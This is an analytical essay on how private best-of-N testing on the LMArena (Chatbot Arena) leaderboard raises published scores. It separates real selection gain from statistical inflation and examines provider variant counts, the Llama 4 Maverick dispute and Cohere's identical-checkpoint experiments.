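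Singh and colleagues also use the simulations to explain the rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a second Google model took the lead a day later. They think a company is unlikely to top the table twice in a week without testing several variants in parallel. Parallel testing is a natural explanation, but the simulations show only that it could produce this pattern. Google could also have produced it by finishing two models and staggering their release dates.

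### LMArena's simulation

LMArena objected in a short technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, named after the plot of the best score against the number of variants. It had read the plot as showing a 100-point gain from 20 variants, while the paper's own summary gives 10. LMArena first objects that the critics sampled from a normal distribution without fitting a Bradley–Terry model, so the result "is entirely driven by the choice" of the variance. In its public response, LMArena calls this variance arbitrary.

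The complaint about the variance is correct. Doubling the spread of the distribution doubles the lift, but nothing in Chatbot Arena's rules or voting records determines what the spread should be, and the critics had no measurement of how much a provider's variants differ. The missing Bradley–Terry fit matters much less, because ratings based on thousands of votes have nearly normal errors, so a normal distribution with the right spread is a good stand-in for a full simulation of the voting.

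In its own simulation, LMArena submitted many identical models to a simulated leaderboard that started from real Chatbot Arena data. It then fitted Bradley–Terry strengths and measured how far the highest score rose above the true one. LMArena reports a gap of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. All of it is inflation, because every variant has the same true rating.

LMArena simulated identical models, which is the worst case for the error it wanted to measure, because inflation is greatest when the variants are equally good. For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, differences in quality could only reduce the 11 points. The critics treat identical variants as the conservative case, which is right for the selection gain but not for inflation.

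The provider chooses which variant to publish after the Bradley–Terry model is fitted, so the choice doesn't change any votes or raise any variant's estimated strength. The error arises when a reader treats the winner's score as an ordinary estimate, although the provider picked it for being high. In LMArena's simulation, which fitted the model in the normal way to identical variants, the best score still came out 11 points too high. Singh and colleagues instead argue that the fitting procedure inflates the ratings, because publishing the best of several variants violates the model's assumption that the comparisons are an unbiased sample.

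### One scaling law, two descriptions

LMArena also appeals to a known scaling law for the bias from choosing the highest score. The law involves the logarithm of the number of variants $M$, the number of battles $n$ and a constant $C$, to which the note gives no value. The formulas for identical variants fix its form:

$$\text{bias} \approx C \sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{n}}$$

*Feedback on Figure 7* calls the number "tiny" because $n$ is at least 3,000 and $M$ at most 50. The square root is only 0.036 for these values, but it must still be multiplied by $C$. The critics' formula for identical variants, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, has the same form. With a noise spread of $347.4/\sqrt{n}$, its constant is $347.4 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 491 points, and $491 \times 0.036$ gives the 17.7 points that Singh and colleagues report for 50 identical variants. LMArena is therefore citing against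 the critics the same law that appears in the critics' own appendix. The two sides disagree about the constant, but not by much, since a bias of 11 points corresponds to a $C$ of about 305.

Comparing LMArena's simulation with the paper's curve for identical variants, instead of the 100-point claim, removes most of the apparent conflict:

| Who | Variants | Reported lift (points) | What the lift consists of |
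|---|---|---|---|
| The critics, opening summary | 10 differing | about 100 | real gain |
| The critics, appendix | 20 differing | about 50 | almost entirely real gain |
| The critics, appendix | 50 identical | 17.7 | inflation |
| The operators | 50 identical | about 11 | inflation |

The larger lifts in the table contain less inflation than the smaller ones. If the variants had the 27-point spread implied by the appendix, the best of 50 would score about 60 points above the average variant. Only about 3 of those points would be inflation, compared with 11 in LMArena's simulation. A critic who treats all 60 points as error overstates the inflation about twentyfold, while a defender who cites the 11 points as the whole benefit of private testing omits most of that benefit.

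### From 17.7 points to 11

About half of the difference between 17.7 and 11 points comes from the critics' shortcut for the expected maximum. Using the exact value for 50 draws lowers their figure to 14.3 points, as the previous section calculated, which leaves 3.3 points to explain.

The most obvious possible explanation is ties, which the critics' calculation leaves out. If a win scores 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and 30% of votes are ties with the rest split evenly between wins and losses, the variance of a single vote is $0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.175$ instead of 0.25. This reduces the spread of the noise by about 16%, to $\sqrt{0.7}$ of its value without ties, and the inflation falls from 14.3 points to 12.0.

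Ties alone would explain the gap only if they made up about 40% of votes, but other small effects could account for part of it. LMArena rounds its figure ("around +11"), and the best of 50 scores varies from run to run. At a tie rate of 30%, the best score has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points in a single run, so an average over a few runs could easily be a point below the expected 12. Errors that the variants share would also lower the figure slightly, and uneven matches would raise it. These effects are hard to estimate without the details of the simulation. A reasonable estimate for 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each is 11 to 14 points.

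However, both sides assume 3,000 votes, while LMArena at the time published scores after only 2,000. By the scaling law, with 2,000 votes LMArena's 11 points become 13.5 for 50 variants, and 12 for the 27 variants that the critics attributed to Meta. These figures assume that the provider chose its variant using all 2,000 votes. If it chose earlier, some of the votes in the published score were cast after the choice, and the inflation had already begun to shrink.

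LMArena also objects that the bias is "asymptotically zero" because the site keeps collecting votes on new prompts. Inflation does shrink toward zero as those votes accumulate, but its size on the day a model enters the leaderboard, when the press and rival companies look at the ranking, is a separate question. The objection also barely applies to the critics' 50 points, which are almost all real gain.

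### Whether a real gain distorts the ranking

Once we separate the two quantities, most of the disagreement is about what a leaderboard is for. LMArena argues in *Feedback on Figure 7* that choosing between fine-tuned versions of a model is "not a problem", because benchmarks are partly meant to help select the best one. In its public response, LMArena adds that early feedback benefits both providers and the community, and that any non-trivial boost in a score has to come from substantial improvements to the model.

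Real gain is therefore not an error in the published score. A visitor who wants to know which of two released models the crowd prefers gets a correct answer, apart from the inflation, however many unreleased variants the provider discarded. The visitor may also get a better model than the provider would otherwise have released. LMArena's word "improvements" is slightly too strong, because testing ten existing variants doesn't improve any of them. It only helps the provider choose a better one to release, unless the provider also trains further on the conversations from the test.

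Singh and colleagues are right that best-of-N testing can distort comparisons between providers, even if every score is perfectly accurate. If one school holds trials with 27 pupils and sends the fastest to a race, while another has to send a pupil drawn by lot, a win for the first school doesn't show that its pupils are faster on the whole, even though the stopwatch is accurate and the medal is deserved. If only some schools were allowed to hold trials, the others would rightly complain. In the same way, when only some providers can search for their best variant on Chatbot Arena, the gap between two providers' scores depends partly on how much each one searched.

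Their conclusion depends on unequal access. LMArena denies that access is unequal and says larger laboratories submit more variants because they develop more models. The technology news site The Decoder quotes a rather cautious commitment from LMArena: "Within our capacity, we are trying to satisfy all requests for testing". Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories in the battles they sampled. Opening private testing to every laboratory would answer the complaint about permission, but it would not give a university group 27 variants to test. However, a company's ability to produce many good candidates is arguably part of what makes it a strong developer.

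The two sides also disagree about whether a gain with Chatbot Arena's voters is worth having. The Decoder reports that LMArena told critics that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". Singh and colleagues worry that providers will tune their models to the site at the expense of general quality. To test this, they trained a seven-billion-parameter model on three data mixtures, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the data from Chatbot Arena. They used a GPT-4o model to judge each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, 500 prompts taken from the site. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

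LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts without human votes, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. The experiment also concerns training on the site's data, not choosing among finished variants. Still, it makes the critics' worry more plausible, because a large gain on prompts from the site came with no gain on the MMLU exam. The MMLU scores moved too little and too irregularly to show that the extra data did harm. For best-of-N testing, this suggests that a real gain with Chatbot Arena's voters and prompts may not carry over to other users and tasks. When a provider's candidates excel at different tasks, testing them on Chatbot Arena favours the one its voters like, which may not be the one an accountant or a programmer would have chosen.

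The largest numbers of variants add less to the distortion from unequal access than one might expect. With a true spread of 20 points and 3,000 votes per variant, a provider that tests three variants can expect a real gain of 16 points over one that submits a single untested model. Testing ten raises the gain to 29 points, and testing 27 raises it to 38. The third variant adds far more than the twenty-seventh, so a provider that tests nothing in private has the most reason to complain, and most of its disadvantage arises even against rivals that test only a handful of variants.

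## How many private variants each provider tested

How much a provider can gain from private testing depends partly on how many variants it tests. LMArena has this number for every provider but does not publish it, and it omits private variants from the voting data it releases. The only count by provider comes from critics of LMArena, Singh and colleagues, who collected battles from the site in early 2025 and prompted the models to identify their developers. They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and far fewer from most other companies.

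In late 2024 Cohere submitted Aya Expanse, a model whose weights anyone can download. Cohere's researchers became suspicious when it seemed to appear in fewer battles than proprietary models did. They asked the operators about this in November and learned during the discussion that some providers were testing several variants in private.

### How the critics counted

Between January and March 2025, the critics used a program to collect 5,864 battles from Chatbot Arena through a web browser, at about 150 a day. In each battle, the program first sent both models the question "Who are you?", or a longer version that asked for only the model's name and trainer. It then sent a question with an obvious answer, such as the capital of England, so that the two models would probably reply alike, and voted for a tie. It recorded each model's name with its answers. If a model with an unfamiliar code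 name answered "Llama, trained by Meta", the critics put it on Meta's list.

Asking models about their identity also protected the ranking, because LMArena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity. The critics' votes therefore should not have changed any model's score. As further precautions, the critics kept their daily volume small and voted for ties.

From 9 to 28 March the critics also collected about 500 battles on the vision leaderboard, a separate ranking for models that can read images. They found 35 private models there, 19 of which were not on their list for the main leaderboard.

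### The counts

| Provider | Main leaderboard | Vision leaderboard only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 27 | 16 | 43 |
| Google | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Amazon | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Cohere | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Nvidia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| xAI | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reka | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| StepFun | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All ten | 56 | 19 | 75 |

Meta accounts for just under half of the variants on the main leaderboard. The critics also found 14 code names that they could not link to a provider, among them kiwi, pegasus and maxwell. Some may belong to providers in the table. For example, one is called anonymous-engine-1, and anonymous-engine-2 is on Meta's list.

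The paper's text gives a different total, 64 private models from ten providers. The number of providers matches the table, but no obvious way of adding up the lists produces 64. The main leaderboard has 56, and the two leaderboards together have 75. Including LMArena's own experimental systems, which the critics list separately, would raise these totals to 62 and 81. The list also gives LMArena's total as five systems but includes six names, and it repeats one of Amazon's code names where a third version of the same model evidently belongs. These discrepancies don't affect the figures for Meta, since all 27 and all 16 names are listed.

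The claim that Meta tested all 27 variants in March alone is less certain. The count covers January to March, and two of them, frost and anonymous-engine-2, had their busiest recorded days in February. Both may still have been on the site in March, but 27 is safer as a figure for the whole quarter.

### How reliable the counts are

A model's answer about its identity is decent but imperfect evidence of who owns it. Anyone can download Meta's Llama models and train them further, and the resulting model's answers may still identify it as Llama. Answers from Nvidia's two variants gave the name Llama Nemotron, and some mentioned both Meta and Nvidia. If the answers from another company's version of Llama had named only Meta, the critics would have counted it as Meta's. LMArena's experimental systems, which pass prompts on to other companies' models, returned answers identifying them as ChatGPT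 or a Google model. The critics correctly attributed these systems to LMArena only because they recognised the code names.

The amount of evidence also varies widely. There are 73 answers naming Meta from kronus and 57 from polus, but only 18 such answers from the seven variants unicorn-engine-1 to unicorn-engine-7 combined. For two of the seven, the attribution rests on a single answer, which falls short of the critics' own standard that a model should name the same provider across several prompts. Still, the seven names differ only in their number and the answers were practically the same, so the variants probably have the same owner. A doubtful answer leaves only a variant's owner uncertain, because the code name comes from the site and shows that the variant existed.

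Meta would still lead after either of two fairly harsh corrections. Without the seven unicorn engines, it would have 20 variants on the main leaderboard, twice as many as Google. If Google owned all 14 unattributed models, Google would have 24, still fewer than Meta's 27. Google would lead only if both corrections applied. LMArena can check the count against its own records, and it disputes six other claims in its public reply to the paper but not this one.

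The totals are more likely to be too low than too high. On a day when the program collected 150 battles, it had about a 1% chance of missing a variant that took part in 3% of the site's battles. For a variant in 1% of battles, the chance was 22%, falling to about 1% if the variant stayed for three days of collecting. But the program collected only 5,864 battles in the 90 days from January to March, which is about 39 days' worth at 150 a day, so it cannot have run at that rate every day. It could easily have missed a short test that fell between two days of collecting. The critics also did not examine LMArena's specialised leaderboards for programming.

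The choice of months matters more for comparisons between companies. Meta released Llama 4 in early April 2025, so the critics were counting variants in the weeks when Meta had most reason to test. They acknowledge this and say they may have undercounted providers with fewer launches in the period. A count made before a major OpenAI release might have put OpenAI at the top. The table is therefore good evidence that a provider can test dozens of variants within three months, but much weaker evidence of which company tests most over a year.

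### Whether everyone could have done the same

To rebut the charge of favouritism, LMArena says it helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models, including vision models, between January 2025 and its reply that spring, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues explain that Cohere had never tested privately before this period, and that its four variants on the main leaderboard were part of their experiments on the benefits of private testing. Cohere's figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a company of its size would ordinarily test.

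The nine tests are better evidence about access. Once Cohere knew it could submit several variants, LMArena accepted them, including two identical checkpoints whose purpose LMArena did not know. A company that asked could evidently get access. The tests don't show how many companies knew they could ask, which is the subject of the critics' main complaint.

The Cohere figures also give a rough check on the critics' count. The critics found six of the nine variants, although LMArena's period was about a month longer. LMArena's comparison implies between three and four and a half tests each for OpenAI and xAI, while the critics found three for OpenAI and one for xAI. Both results fit a count that misses some variants but is not wildly wrong.

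Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and conclude that only certain providers knew about the option. This is possible, but the same list has no variants from Mistral, DeepSeek, Microsoft or Anthropic, which had five public models on the site at the time. Anthropic probably knew at least as much about private testing as Reka and StepFun, which had one variant each. A provider could be missing from the list because it did not know about private testing, had nothing to test that quarter, preferred other tests or owned some of the 14 unattributed models.

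LMArena has since added a sentence to its policy allowing all providers to test multiple variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints". Capacity is limited because every battle has only two places, and a private variant takes one that could have gone to a public model. On 31 January 2025, two Google variants called enigma and goblin filled 88 of the 304 places in the battles that the critics collected. On 12 March, three Meta variants filled 59 of 304. LMArena gives new models extra weight when it draws the pairs, and according to Singh and colleagues this applies to private variants too. If everyone may test as many variants as the site can handle, the providers with the most variants will get the most places, unless LMArena rations the places.

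No one appears to have published a count by provider for any later period. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models for roughly the first two years of the site. The critics recorded 89 code names in three months, including the unattributed ones. If LMArena counts each variant as one test, those would be almost 30% of the pre-release tests. At a steady pace, three months would account for about an eighth, so private testing had probably become more common by early 2025.

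Private testing has continued since the dispute. In its introduction to the platform, LMArena presents the practice as a benefit to visitors, who get to try new models early. Wikiwand's *Arena (AI platform)* names two later examples, OpenAI's GPT-5 as "summit" and a Google image model as "Nano Banana". These code names don't show how many other variants the companies tested and dropped.

### What a count of variants leaves out

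Inflation depends on how many candidates a provider had for one release. The critics counted variants by provider, which only roughly approximates that number. One of Google's ten variants, zizou-10, identified itself as Gemma, Google's family of freely downloadable models, while the others answered only that Google had trained them. Google released several Gemini and Gemma models during these months, and a variant of one model is hardly a candidate for the release of another. Amazon's seven code names also fall into three groups, called raspberry, apricot and cobalt. Meta's 27 variants may not all have been candidates for the same model either, because Meta released two Llama 4 models at once.

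Some of the variants may also have been successive drafts. Amazon's raspberry models had their busiest days on 3 February, 21 February, 22 February and 6 March, and the last three are numbered v1 to v3. Testing earlier drafts doesn't inflate the rating of a developer that always releases its latest version, because it isn't choosing by score, but it does if the developer goes back to an earlier version that scored higher. A list of code names doesn't show which of these a developer did.

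The number of votes for each variant is unknown, but the answers that the critics recorded roughly indicate how often visitors saw each one. In the sample, Google's ten variants named their maker 985 times, and Meta's 27 on the main leaderboard did so 623 times. On average, each Google variant appeared about four times as often as each Meta variant. If votes followed the same pattern, the random spread in Google's scores would have been about half that in Meta's. Meta's scores could then have been inflated more, both because it tested more variants and because each received fewer votes. But the variants differed widely from these averages. One Google variant, enigma, gave 220 of the 985 answers, while some of Meta's were barely on the site at all, and a variant withdrawn after a few dozen votes hardly counts as a candidate.

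The critics also had no scores for the private variants, so they could not measure how much the variants differed or check whether the provider published the highest-scoring one. In the conference version of their abstract, Singh and colleagues write that one provider tested 27 private variants before it made one public in second place. The events did happen in that order, and it would be surprising if the provider, Meta, had collected all those scores and ignored them. But nobody outside Meta and LMArena has matched the published model to one of the variants' code names. The published model's name included the date 26 March, near the end of the critics' collection period, so it may not have been one of the 27.

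### The Llama 4 Maverick case

The second-place model caused a separate scandal that people often cite as proof that private testing inflates scores. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. Its announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, promoted Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The newsletter also contains an early guess that Meta had tested seven or more variants and benefited from the best one's lucky score.

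The model that people could download was different from the one on the leaderboard. Meta had disclosed this in fine print, according to a Kylie Robison article quoted in Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the model's leaderboard name, and LMArena did not specifically forbid customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But the leaderboard entry did not indicate that the score belonged to a model readers couldn't get. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions.

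LMArena responded within days that Meta's reading of the policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the downloadable version to the leaderboard and announced a change to its rules. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons in those battles. Spider, one of the code-named variants, was similarly effusive when it answered the critics' question about its identity, but the similar style is not enough to show that it was the published model.

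By 12 April the downloadable Maverick had its own rating and ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautions that score differences between models are often marginal, so a drop of thirty places may sound larger than it is. In its reply to Singh and colleagues in late April, LMArena wrote that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models. Yet the experimental Maverick had been on the public leaderboard although Meta had not released its weights.

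Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later confirmed part of the story, telling the Financial Times in an interview published in January 2026 that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun said Mark Zuckerberg was so upset that he sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. LeCun has also said that he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, so he may have been repeating what colleagues told him. In the quoted remarks, he described using a different model for each test and did not mention choosing among many private variants by their scores.

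Even if everything in these accounts is right, the gap between the two Mavericks does not measure inflation. Let $\theta_E$ and $\theta_R$ be the true ratings of the experimental and the released version, and $\varepsilon_E$ and $\varepsilon_R$ the luck in their scores. Then

$$\text{observed gap} = (\theta_E - \theta_R) + (\varepsilon_E - \varepsilon_R)$$

If Meta chose the experimental version for its high score, $\varepsilon_E$ is positive on average, and that average is the inflation. Nobody chose the released version for its leaderboard score, so $\varepsilon_R$ averages zero. The expected gap between the two scores is therefore the inflation plus the true difference between the models. That difference could be large, because Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation. The expected inflation from testing 27 variants with 2,000 votes each is at most about 15.5 points.

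Measuring the inflation would have required fresh votes for the experimental version. Any drop from its original score of 1417 would have been an estimate of the luck in that score. Testing the released version instead gave visitors the information they needed about the model they could use, but it couldn't separate luck from a difference in quality between the two versions.

The gap between the experimental and released versions of Maverick doesn't measure the real gain from private testing, because there is no evidence that the released version was typical of Meta's 27 variants or even one of them. Readers were misled mainly because one model's score was used to advertise another. This could have happened with a single private variant, and more votes on the experimental version would not have corrected it.

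The 30 April 2026 edition of LMArena's rules requires a provider to confirm in writing that the model it tested before release is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, LMArena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test it again. The rule does not prevent best-of-N testing.

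## The live test with identical and differing checkpoints

Nobody could separate luck from quality in the Maverick case, because the two models differed and Meta did not publish its private scores. In March 2025 Cohere's researchers avoided both problems by submitting two identical copies of one of their own models to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069. They also submitted two different checkpoints (saved versions) of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Chance alone easily explains the 17-point gap between the identical copies, but the 38-point gap between the checkpoints probably reflects some real difference. These appear to be the only published experiments with private best-of-N testing on the live leaderboard.

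### Two copies of one model

Aya Vision is a family of Cohere models that accept images as well as text, with versions of 8 and 32 billion parameters. Singh and colleagues submitted the smaller one, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. They stopped at two copies to take up less of the voters' time. The scores probably come from the vision leaderboard, because that is where the critics found the only two code-named Cohere models, asterix and buttercup, whose answers identified them as Aya Vision.

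The paper lists the intervals as ±21/22 for the copy at 1052 and ±19/23 for the copy at 1069. Each interval has two margins because bootstrapped intervals can be asymmetrical, but the paper doesn't indicate which margin is the upper one. Averaging the two margins and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 11 points for each copy. By the formula for evenly matched opponents, that corresponds to roughly 1,000 votes per copy. On LMArena's vision leaderboard from November 2025, a Tencent model with a margin of ±21 had 809 votes, which supports this estimate.

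The errors of the two copies are nearly independent, so the standard error of the gap between them is

$$\sqrt{11.0^2 + 10.7^2} \approx 15.3$$

The observed gap of 17 points is about 1.1 standard errors. If Cohere repeated the test many times, the copies would differ by 17 points or more in about 27% of the repeats and by less than 5 points in about 25%. The average gap would be 12 points.

Singh and colleagues call this test a "very conservative lower bound" on the gains from multiple submissions. Identical copies are the conservative case for the selection gain, but a single result that came out larger than average is not a lower bound. The gap also overstates the benefit of a second submission, because it compares the higher-scoring copy with the lower-scoring one, whereas a provider that submits only one copy can expect an average score. The expected benefit of the second copy is therefore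 half the expected gap, or about 6 points. This matches the noise spread of 11 multiplied by 0.56, the expected maximum of two standard normal draws.

The best estimate of the copies' shared true rating in this test is about 1061, so the higher score was probably about 8 points too high. That estimate is rough, because it has an error of nearly 8 points even with the votes for both copies combined.

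Four other models ranked between the two copies. The vision leaderboard is so crowded that a small difference in score can move a model several places. In the November copy of the leaderboard, for example, seven models have scores between 1014 and 1027.

### The objection that the intervals overlap

LMArena replied that the two scores were "within the expected statistical noise" and that the critics had left out the confidence intervals it had shared. The revised paper of 12 May 2025 includes the intervals in its plot. LMArena also quotes slightly different scores, 1069 (±27) and 1054 (±18/22), and neither side explains the discrepancy. With LMArena's figures, the gap is 15 points, or 0.9 standard errors, which is even less unusual.

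The two copies are the same model, so LMArena is right that the gap between their scores gives no reason to think they perform differently. But a provider that picks the higher score still gains from luck, and with identical copies that gain is normally within the noise.

For the same reason, wide intervals don't protect against inflation. Wider intervals mean noisier scores, so selecting the highest score inflates it more. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) makes a related point about leaderboards that rank models by accuracy on fixed tests: separate intervals for each model don't establish that the top-ranked model is the best. In simulations calibrated to one such leaderboard, the reported winner was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

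LMArena adds that there is "no evidence that rankings would differ". At the time, it set a model's official rank by counting only the competitors whose whole interval lay above the model's own. The lower copy's interval reached about 1073, and the four models between the copies all scored below 1069, so none of them could have lowered its official rank. A stronger competitor whose interval began at 1080, for instance, would have counted against the lower copy but not against the higher one, whose interval reached about 1088. The copies might therefore have had the same official rank or different ones, even though four places separated them by score.

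Singh, Nan and colleagues repeated the critics' claim in their NeurIPS 2025 slides, saying the experiment shows that a provider can raise its score even with identical checkpoints. A provider can do this, but the experiment adds little support for the claim. However visitors voted, one copy would almost certainly have finished above the other, and the critics could have reported the difference as a gain. The theorem about the maximum had already established that such a gain exists.

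Unlike the theorem, a live test can check whether the printed margins of error are wide enough. The usual calculation treats votes as independent, but real votes may not be. Singh and colleagues found that about a fifth of the single-turn prompts that reached Cohere's models from Chatbot Arena were duplicates or near-duplicates, and that the share rose to 26.5% in March 2025. If many votes concern the same few prompts, a thousand of them may contain less information than a thousand independent votes. The scores of identical copies would then vary more than the margins suggest, and inflation would be larger than calculated.

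The Aya-Vision-8B result shows no sign of this, since a gap of 1.1 standard errors is unremarkable, but one pair can't rule it out. The 17-point gap alone gives a 95% confidence interval for the noise spread of about 5 to nearly 400 points.

### Two different checkpoints

For the second comparison, Singh and colleagues used two versions of Aya-Vision-32B. Both were strong candidates for release based on Cohere's internal tests, and each was slightly better on a different set of benchmarks. One scored 1097 (±29/25) and the other 1059 (±18/23), and nine models ranked between them.

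| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | Chance of such a gap between equal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-Vision-8B copies, critics' figures | 17 | 15.3 | 1.1 | 27% |
| Aya-Vision-8B copies, LMArena's figures | 15 | 17.1 | 0.9 | 38% |
| Aya-Vision-32B checkpoints | 38 | 17.3 | 2.2 | 3% |

The unlabelled arms matter a little more here, since the gap is 2.4 standard errors if the shorter arms face each other and 2.0 if the longer ones do. The two checkpoints' intervals overlap in both cases, but overlap is a poor test of whether two models differ. Two equally wide 95% intervals separate completely only if the gap is at least about 2.8 standard errors, which happens by chance less than 1% of the time. LMArena applied its overlap argument only to the identical copies, where it leads to the right answer. The same argument would dismiss the difference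 between the larger models, which is probably real.

However, the 3% figure assumes that Cohere tested exactly two checkpoints of this size. Singh and colleagues write that the plot shows "the extreme ends of the scores obtained by the two models", which is an odd way to describe only two scores. If they had tested more checkpoints and reported only the highest and lowest scores, equal models with this much noise would show a gap of at least 38 points about 7% of the time with three checkpoints and 18% with five.

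At most three of the nine unreleased Cohere models that LMArena counted could have been variants of Aya-Vision-32B. Four of Cohere's code-named models on the main leaderboard identified themselves as Command, a different Cohere family, and two others must be the identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B. The paper otherwise refers only to two variants of Aya-Vision-32B and calls 1097 and 1059 their final scores, so two is the most natural reading. Even with three, the result would point towards a real difference, though less strongly.

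Cohere's researchers used internal tests to choose two contrasting checkpoints before any votes came in, so the choice could not favour a pair in which one had been lucky in the voting and the other unlucky.

The size of the real difference is very uncertain. A 95% interval for it runs from about 4 to 72 points. The observed 38 points are also more likely to be too high than too low if release candidates usually differ by less than that. Suppose the true spread among such candidates is 20 points, as in the critics' worked example. The expected real difference is then the observed gap multiplied by the share of its variance that comes from quality:

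$$38 \times \frac{2 \times 20^2}{2 \times 20^2 + 17.3^2} \approx 28$$

The other 10 points would be luck. If the true spread were only 10 points, the real difference would be about 15 points, and luck would account for most of the gap.

Choosing the better of the two checkpoints raised the score by 19 points, half the 38-point gap that the paper presents as a realistic estimate of what multiple submissions are worth. As with the identical copies, the gain is measured from the midpoint of the two scores, which is what a provider choosing blindly would get on average. With a true spread of 20 points, about 14 of the 19 would be real gain.

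This comparison does give the critics some support on a different question, how much a provider learns from private testing. Both checkpoints scored highly in Cohere's internal tests, with neither clearly ahead, but Chatbot Arena's voters seem to have preferred one. A 28-point difference would mean that the better checkpoint wins 54% of its battles against the other. Knowing this helps a company that wants to place highly choose between checkpoints, while a competitor that relied only on its own benchmarks would have had to guess which one voters preferred.

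### A better experiment

Neither comparison included fresh votes for the winner, so neither measured inflation directly. Later scores of the public model don't measure it reliably either. On the November 2025 copy of the vision leaderboard, the public Aya-Vision-32B is rated 995 (±22), 64 points below the lower of the two test scores. That difference is too large to plausibly come from choosing between two or three checkpoints. The ratings of the whole field may have shifted in the meantime, and the public model may not be the checkpoint that scored 1097.

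Re-testing the winner would have shown little anyway with only two copies. The expected drop in its rating is 6 points, but even with 4,000 new votes on it, the measured drop would have a standard deviation of about 10 points, mostly because of luck in the winner's original rating.

A more informative test would use ten identical copies with 1,000 votes each. Equal vote counts would keep copies with noisier scores from winning too often. The best copy should score about 17 points too high. The operators would then collect 4,000 fresh votes for the winner and rescore it using only those votes. The measured drop would have a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, so one run would almost always show some decline. Averaging four runs would reduce the uncertainty to about 4 points. Each run would take 14,000 votes.

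The second round should also include one of the losing copies, chosen at random. If the whole scale shifted between rounds, as it may have done for Aya Vision, both copies' scores would shift together, and the experimenters would not mistake the shift for the winner losing its first-round luck. The scatter of the ten first-round scores would also measure the spread of the noise to within about a quarter of its value, which would be a far better check on LMArena's published margins of error than a single pair.

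The same design works for checkpoints that differ, as long as all of them get fresh votes. The winner's lead over the average checkpoint in the first round estimates the selection gain, and its lead in the second round estimates the real gain. The difference between the two is the inflation.

LMArena has the votes for every private variant, so it could run a version of this experiment without collecting new ones. It could randomly split each variant's votes in half, pick each provider's winner using the first half, and score that winner using the second. Repeating this with many random splits would show how much inflation real sets of variants produce, including Meta's 27. Scores based on half the votes are noisier, so the result would overstate the inflation in the full scores, but LMArena could correct for this using the known relation between votes and noise. Both halves would also come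 from the same weeks, so this method would miss any change in the voters or their prompts after a model's release.

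## How large the inflation is against real rating gaps

LMArena estimates that testing 50 identical variants inflates a model's score by 11 points, which raises its win rate by less than two percentage points. But on the leaderboard of November 2026, 11 points would have moved a model from tenth place to fourth, because the top models have nearly equal scores. The inflation is largest when a model enters the leaderboard and would shrink to about one point after tens of thousands of votes, which most of the top models now have.

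### The gaps at the top

On 18 November 2026, Arena's text chat leaderboard ranked 422 models from about 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). A second Arena listing gives the votes and margins but no model names, so the names below come from matching provider, price and score across the two listings. Where a match is uncertain, the row gives only the provider.

| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
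|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 |
| 3 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,375 | 3–11 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1502 ± 5 | 20,511 | 3–14 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,260 | 3–14 |
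| 9 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1497 ± 4 | 62,675 | 4–20 |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 1497 ± 5 | 26,806 | 4–21 |
| 11 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1496 ± 3 | 89,177 | 6–20 |
| 12 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ± 4 | 65,309 | 7–21 |
| 13 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 1493 ± 6 | 15,563 | 7–26 |
| 14 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1491 ± 4 | 45,519 | 9–28 |
| 15 | (Google) | 1490 ± 9 | 4,741 | 7–33 |
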